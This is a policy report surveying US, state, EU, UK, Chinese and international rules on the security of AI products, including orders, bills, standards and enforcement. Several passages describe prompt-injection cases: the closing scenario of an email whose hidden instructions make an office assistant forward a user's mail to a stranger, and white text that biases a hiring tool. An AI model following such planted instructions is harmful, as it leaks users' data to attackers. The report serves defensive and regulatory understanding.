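The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who get into a computer without authorisation. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account may not have done that. The law also forbids damaging a computer, and its definition of damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. Musser and colleagues advised Congress not to change the law, because a new crime of "AI hacking" might be too broad and other laws probably already cover malicious attacks.

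Federal policy has followed that advice. Section 4 of the June 2026 order directs the attorney general to prioritize existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud when criminals use AI. It creates no new offence, as Mondaq points out.

The workshop's request for clearer rules has had less effect. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has long claimed the power to act against companies that fail to protect customers' data with "reasonable" security. Musser and colleagues thought the commission could apply the same reasoning to a vulnerable AI product, and asked regulators to state minimum standards. Three years later, companies have plenty of guidance, but no general federal rule defines reasonable security for an AI assistant that reads email from strangers.

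Researchers who look for flaws in AI systems also still face legal risk. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt people testing generative AI from a ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the main obstacle for these researchers was the companies' control over their own platforms, such as their ability to suspend accounts, which an exemption would not change.

The workshop gave a practical reason for funding defences. One participant said that putting a model into a product takes two lines of code, while defending it can take hundreds. Popular programming libraries made it easy to add a model but offered little help with defending it. Public funds have paid for some free tools, including Dioptra and the testing software from DARPA's GARD programme. Under the June order, the White House budget office is to look for existing grants that could support "advanced AI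 vulnerability detection", which in context means using AI to find flaws in software. That may be worth funding, but the workshop didn't propose it.

### The Pentagon's legal duties

Congress has been most specific about the military. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a policy on securing all its AI. Under section 1512, the policy must deal with threats such as data poisoning, tampering and model theft.

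Section 1513 could affect commercial developers more. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for companies that supply it with advanced AI, and to put the requirements into contracts. The framework must cover risks from insiders and suppliers, and attempts to steal or alter a model. A company that strengthens its defences to win a military contract will often protect its other customers too, because they use the same weights and servers. But it could instead build a separate, better-protected system for the Pentagon and leave its ordinary product unchanged.

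The act's intelligence provisions also require the NSA's AI Security Center to produce guidance on weaknesses in AI and its supply chain that foreign states could use for theft or sabotage.

For the Pentagon, these sections come close to the assurance framework that the commission wanted in 2021. They provide for reports to congressional committees but not to the public, so commercial customers can't see whether the Pentagon met its deadline or what it now requires. Congress usually finishes the annual defence act in December and often attaches other bills to it, so proposals still waiting for a vote could pass as part of the 2027 act.

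### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes it as a response to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people.

The president had been ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft. The main change reduced the maximum time the government could examine a model from 90 days to 30. Sacks said the shorter period would let companies run the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release.

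*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 30 days for some tasks and 60 for others.

| Task | Responsible | Due in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies' computers | CISA | July 2 | CISA issued Directive 26-04 on patching in June |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | July 2 | White House announced it on July 14 |
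| Create a classified test of models' cyber capability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Threshold remains classified |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Finished in early August but not published |

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using the classified test. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence.

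The administration kept the finished framework private. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean it had to be broadcast to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on the framework agreed to it. On September 10, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

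According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applied only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Sacks had said earlier that the framework was for large jumps in cyber capability, not every new version.

Critics disagree about whether the order is really voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that a voluntary order would do almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a fiction. Later events give Thierer some support. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government had already restricted one Anthropic release through export controls, which it later lifted, and had asked OpenAI to limit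 one of its own releases. Companies that saw this may not feel free to refuse a review.

### A clearinghouse for other people's software

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, has a clearer job. It is meant to collect reports of software flaws, remove duplicates, check that each flaw is real and decide which to fix first. AI can now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several companies may waste time scanning the same program. White House (2026) says Gold Eagle has begun taking in reports of flaws, and promises speed and scale never seen before.

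Confirmed flaws go to software makers through a disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Taking part is voluntary. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that the Treasury's statements suggest an early focus on banks.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the official promises about Gold Eagle were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. That is a real problem, and the volunteers who maintain much open-source software could use the help. But Gold Eagle mainly protects ordinary programs from attackers who use AI.

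### What the order does for AI systems themselves

Most of the order is about the damage AI could do to other computers. Its test measures a model's ability to attack, not to resist attack, so a model with modest abilities and access to the mailboxes of 10,000 businesses could fall below the threshold even if it were very easy to hijack. The order includes no test for prompt injection and doesn't require limits on what an agent can do.

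The order does help AI security in a few ways. Its statement of policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, although no later section specifically assigns an agency to stop distillation or the theft of weights. When a company hands over a model, the order requires the arrangement to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. According to Axios, the framework calls for secure storage and detailed logs of who uses the model during the review. These rules protect the weights while the government has access to them, so they mainly address a risk that the review itself creates.

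Gold Eagle may also find flaws in the ordinary software around AI products, where some of the worst incidents have started. But it probably would not have stopped the attack on the LiteLLM library, because the attackers used a stolen credential, not a programming mistake that a scanner could have found. It is also poorly suited to dealing with a model's tendency to follow instructions in hidden text, because it was built for flaws that can be patched.

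The criminal section covers people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully, which arguably includes attackers who hijack someone else's agent. Prosecutors would be applying existing laws, so the practical gain would be more attention to such cases.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the later order's tasks resemble those in the 2023 order. The important difference for AI security is that the 2023 order required developers to tell the government how they protected their model weights at all times, not just during a review.

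In October the president announced a task force on AI's security risks, the "Super Intelligence Force", which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical industries. CISA had no visible role in the project, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later, experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA's absence could make it harder to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. On November 12, the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Standards could improve the security of AI products, but so far the task force has only discussed them.

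### Bills waiting in Congress

Several pending bills deal more directly with attacks on AI. H.R. 9363 would write NIST's testing centre into law and, according to Roll Call, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee voted unanimously for the bill in June. An administration can currently rename the centre or redirect its work without asking Congress, and the bill would make some of those changes harder.

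On the same day, the committee approved a bill for a voluntary NIST programme to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws. This is close to what the 2023 workshop wanted, and it could give researchers somewhere to record weaknesses that don't qualify for a CVE number. Reporting would be voluntary, so the programme's count would still be too low. The same committee approved a similar bill in September 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended, so committee approval is weak evidence that a law will follow.

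House Republicans introduced four more bills in November, according to ExecutiveGov. The most relevant, the AI INSIGHT Act, would have CISA help civilian agencies see which AI agents are running on their networks, limit each agent to the access its job requires, monitor it and shut it off. The bill's sponsor, Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, called every agent "a new potential target for adversaries".

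This is sound engineering advice because limiting a system's permissions has worked much better in tests than training models to resist attacks or filtering attacks out. The bill would cover only federal civilian systems, but agencies are large customers, and a vendor that adds these controls for them could easily offer the same controls to all its customers.

The other three bills would do less for AI products. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, but with no power to punish anyone. The aviation industry has learned a great deal from a similar arrangement for aircraft accidents, but the board would depend on companies' willingness to explain what went wrong. The BRIDGE AI Act would bring outside AI specialists into CISA for a trial period, and the SECURE IT Act would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's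 existing responsibility for the information technology industry. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that had recommended going further. Under its proposal, the government would treat AI as a critical industry of its own, with CISA in charge of helping to protect models and data centres.

Three of the four November bills would give new work to CISA, which the White House has left out of its task force. Congress has little time to pass any of the pending bills, including the two about NIST. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced.

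### California and New York

States have imposed weaker versions of the duties that the federal government dropped. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.

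The law doesn't require a particular level of security. A developer could honestly describe modest security and still comply, although competitors, customers and journalists could read the description. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, including breaking its own published promises.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so this provision would not require a company to report that a spy had copied its best model if nobody was hurt.

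New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law and requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish frameworks. It gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law covers the security of a business that connects a finished model to its own email, where most of the prompt-injection flaws in this history have appeared.

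The state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, the president ordered that a task force be set up to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funds conditional on states not having "onerous" AI laws, according to McDermott. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both laws remain in place unless a court or Congress overrides them.

### The recommendations and their status

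| Recommendation | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI assurance framework | NSCAI, 2021 | Partly adopted: voluntary NIST guidance, with a legal duty for the Pentagon |
| Dedicated red teams | NSCAI, 2021 | Partly adopted: several agencies have them, but there is no shared service for the whole government |
| Sharing of information about attacks and flaws | Workshop report, 2023 | Partly adopted: voluntary channels with unstable legal protection |
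| Minimum security standards from regulators | Workshop report, 2023 | Not taken up for commercial AI in general |
| No new anti-hacking law for AI | Workshop report, 2023 | Adopted |
| Public money for open-source security tools | Workshop report, 2023 | Partly adopted |
| Government test beds or audits | Workshop report, 2023 | Partly adopted: testing continues, but the centre may not publish its assessments |
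| Compulsory reports on how developers protect weights | Executive order, October 2023 | Reversed in January 2025 |
| AI information-sharing centre | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Pending, with no deadline |
| Security requirements for the Pentagon's AI suppliers | Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Adopted in law; results not public |
| Early government access to powerful models | Executive order, June 2026 | Adopted as a voluntary, unpublished framework |
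| Clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Executive order, June 2026 | Adopted, mainly for software other than AI |
| Legal basis for NIST's AI testing centre | H.R. 9363 | Pending |
| NIST programme to track AI flaws | House science committee bill | Pending |
| Controls on agents in federal networks | AI INSIGHT Act | Pending |
| Published plans for protecting unreleased weights | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Adopted in California; takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027 |

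## What have other governments required of AI developers?

The European Union has the most detailed binding law on AI security, but the part that deals most directly with attacks on products will not apply until December 2027. Britain has a thorough but voluntary standard. China's binding rules for AI services mainly control what chatbots produce. For now, ordinary data-protection law does more to help someone whose email leaks through an AI assistant than any rule written for AI does.

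### High-risk products in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, including American and Chinese ones, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which are defined mostly by how they are used. These include software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in a regulated product such as a medical device. An assistant that answers office email is normally not considered high-risk.

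The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a line of white text that makes a hiring tool rank one applicant first is an input designed to make a model err.

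The word "appropriate" leaves the required level open. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a plain-language summary, adds only that the measures should suit the system's risks and context. Technical standards were supposed to provide the detail, but they are late. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties on July 8, 2026, less than four weeks before they were due to start, because of this delay, the slow appointment of national regulators, and the cost to companies of complying without guidance.

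| Who has the duty | When it applies | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Developers of models released before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | The AI Office |
| Makers of systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools | December 2, 2027 | National authorities, or the AI Office if the same company made the model |
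| Makers of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | National authorities |
| Makers and users of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | Mostly national authorities |

A company that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without having to comply with Article 15. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

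The July amendments also affect suppliers. A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs, and can be fined if it doesn't. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The exemption would cover a library like LiteLLM, whose compromise in March 2026 exposed credentials at many companies.

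### The most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose what the act calls "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it. The July amendments did not postpone any of these requirements.

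A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Under its chapter on safety and security, each company sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups other than states, a standard close to the third of RAND's five security levels. The company must keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights of an unreleased model, encrypt the weights, limit who can reach them, and have outsiders check its defences. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

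The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. California requires companies to report such a theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

Companies do not have to sign the code. The European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office how it does so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

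The AI Office can seek fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been the main supervisor of products built on a model from the same company or corporate group. For these products it can inspect offices, demand access to the system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. The AI Office would therefore supervise ChatGPT, while national authorities would supervise a Microsoft assistant that runs on OpenAI's model. Neither can enforce a general security requirement for an assistant that isn't high-risk, because the act doesn't contain one.

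### Britain's code becomes a European standard

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It has 13 principles, and vendors that only sell models or components come under other guidelines, according to *UK Announces ‘World-First’ Cyber Code of Practice for Companies Developing AI* (Jackson, 2025). The government intended from the start to turn the code into an international standard, and said it would submit it to ETSI, a European standards organisation, and then update the UK text to match the result (UK government, 2025).

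ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025. The specification divided the 13 principles into 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. In December, the specification became a full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026, to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

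That deadline applied to the standards bodies, not to companies. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation behind it, so meeting the standard does not automatically count towards compliance with the AI Act. A company must follow the standard only if it has promised to, for instance in a contract. A government department or a large bank could make it a condition of buying an AI product, which is probably the quickest way for the standard to gain some force.

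The standard's requirements address many of the attacks that companies have faced. A developer that offers its model through a public interface must limit abuse, for example by capping the rate of queries, which would slow down anyone copying the model. Developers must record where they got public training data, and should note the address and date of each page, so that they can trace poisoned material later. They must publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that customers can check that nobody has altered a model's files. Developers and the businesses that run their systems must each publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities.

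The standard distinguishes what a company "shall" do from what it "should" do, and some of the most useful measures are only in the second group. Companies must test a system before release and keep logs, but the standard only recommends that they use independent testers and analyse the logs for signs of a breach.

The introduction to ETSI's standard names indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs special treatment, but none of the numbered provisions mentions it. Its examples of attacks to plan for are data poisoning and two ways of extracting facts about the training data. The standard also requires companies to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks", although researchers had broken almost every defence they tested rigorously. Another provision states that extra risk will remain whatever controls a company applies. An auditor would need a measurable test to decide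 whether a product had passed, and the standard doesn't set one.

### China's filings and standards

China regulated chatbots before the EU did. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must protect what users type, use training data from lawful sources, and handle complaints. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities.

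"Security" has a broad meaning in these rules. A technical document from 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks that providers must control, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of sampled answers are acceptable. Those figures measure control of content, not whether a stranger can hijack the service. Providers must also monitor inputs for malicious attacks, including injection, and regularly check their software for vulnerabilities. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge filings, so a company that wants approval has a strong reason to follow it.

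China also applies broader binding rules to AI. Regulations in force since January 2025 require providers of generative AI to secure their training data. A 2021 rule requires makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. Western security researchers have warned that this gives the state early knowledge of flaws it could exploit. It isn't clear whether a chatbot's tendency to follow instructions in hidden text would count as a vulnerability in a network product.

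On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could cover attacks on agents, but developers do not yet have to do anything as a result of the promise.

### Advice from allied agencies

Cybersecurity agencies in the US, the UK and other allied countries have published a series of joint guides. Agencies in 18 countries supported the first, a November 2023 guide to developing AI securely. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the ETSI standard builds on that guide and the British code.

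A second guide, in April 2024, advised organisations that run models built by someone else to ask the developer for a threat model (an account of likely attacks), check that nobody had tampered with the files, and restrict access to the weights. A third guide, on data, in May 2025, recommended publishing hashes of training data so that users can detect when an attacker has bought an expired domain and replaced its pages. The May 2026 guidance on agents belongs to the same series.

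None of these guides is binding, but they could matter in a dispute. European data-protection law requires "appropriate" security without listing the measures, and a regulator could reasonably ask why a company ignored published advice from its own government's experts.

### The Paris Call

France organised the newest international agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9, 2026. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists six countries that signed (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), along with ten companies and four civil-society groups. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

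Reports differ about Japan's role. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an early supporter, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reports that, according to the French presidency, Japan and the UK joined the video conference and only the six countries signed.

The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, make everyone involved in AI accountable, and share warnings of serious incidents. Results that aren't sensitive would go into a public directory in a standard format. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers also promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of interrupting their models, but that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. No international authority could order a company to suspend a model, according to Diario Huarpe's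 *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

Shared warnings could help with hijacked assistants, because the same attack often works on several companies' models. But the planned evaluations mainly cover loss of control and what people could do with a powerful model, and the alerts are for serious incidents, which probably would not include the theft of one customer's email.

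### One leaked email under each set of rules

Suppose a company sells an office assistant that runs on its own servers. A stranger sends a user an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards another of the user's emails to the stranger. The table shows what each set of rules would require of the company. It lists the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, separately from the AI Act.

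| Rules | Before release | After discovery | Toward the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary office assistant | No general security duty; separate duties for the developer of a very capable model | A report only if a model covered by Article 55 caused a serious incident | Nothing specific to the leak |
| EU AI Act, high-risk system (from December 2027) | Resistance to attack, testing and documentation | A fix, and a report of any serious incident, usually within 15 days | Instructions that cover known security limits; notice of corrective action |
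| Data-protection law in the EU and UK | Security appropriate to the risk | Notice to the regulator within 72 hours if personal data leaked, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Prompt notice to the business customer; notice to affected people if the risk to them is high |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, if the assistant counts as a product | No known exploitable flaws (from December 2027) | A first warning to the authorities within 24 hours if attackers are using the flaw (since September 2026) | Notice to affected users |
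| UK code and ETSI standard (voluntary) | Threat modelling, limited permissions and security testing | A patch where possible | Notice of security updates and of threats the developer can't remove |
| China, if the service is public | Possibly a security assessment and filing | A fix, and perhaps a report to the ministry within two days | Notice to people whose data leaked, unless the company has prevented harm |
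| Allied agencies' guides (voluntary) | Limited access and testing | An incident plan | No duty |
| Paris Call (voluntary) | Some independent testing of advanced models | A shared alert if the incident is serious | No duty |

The European duties to notify regulators and customers would usually not apply if a researcher reports a flaw that nobody has used, because no personal data has leaked to a criminal and attackers are not exploiting anything. Microsoft says EchoLeak was such a case. The company took about four months to fix the flaw and then published it, and no European rule in the table set a deadline for either step. The ETSI standard would have required Microsoft to tell users about the security update, but also without a deadline.

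If a criminal is the first to find a flaw in an AI assistant, data-protection law imposes the clearest duties, but they start only when a company becomes aware that data has leaked. If a business has bought the assistant from another company, that business must usually notify the regulator and the people affected of the leak, while the seller only has to inform the business. The business may therefore depend on the seller's logs to find out what happened.

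The ETSI rule on permissions applies before release and limits a product's access to what it needs to function. A seller could still justify each of an email assistant's permissions separately and ship a product that meets all three conditions for data theft. A better requirement would make sellers assess the permissions in combination.

The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover services that run only on a provider's servers, such as the hosted assistant, but it might cover the same assistant when a customer installs it as an app.

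### Have the rules changed what companies do?

There is little public evidence that any of these rules has made AI products harder to attack. Article 15 doesn't apply yet, the AI Office has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026, and the ETSI standard is a year old. Leading developers made their models much more resistant to attack during 2026, but they also wanted to reassure customers and do well in public contests, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to a regulator.

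A developer's signature on the EU code is weak evidence that its customers' data is safe. xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter in 2025, yet in 2026 it left a reported data leak in Grok unfixed for at least 11 weeks. This doesn't show that xAI broke the code, because the code's security measures protect a model's weights, not users' conversations.

The evidence that companies complete the required assessment is clearer in China, where 346 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of March 2025. But filing shows only that a company submitted its documents and passed tests that were mostly about content.

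The best example of a rule changing a chatbot is Italy's use of data-protection law against ChatGPT. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data-protection authority cited the breach and the lack of a legal basis for collecting training data, and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. Before the service returned, OpenAI published more information about its use of personal data, gave Europeans a way to object to training on their data, and added an age check for Italian users. Most of these changes concerned privacy rights rather than security.

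Britain could test its own code fairly cheaply, because DSIT surveyed businesses by telephone a year before the code appeared. Repeating the survey would show whether more businesses now have specific security practices for AI, and a new question could show whether they had heard of the code.
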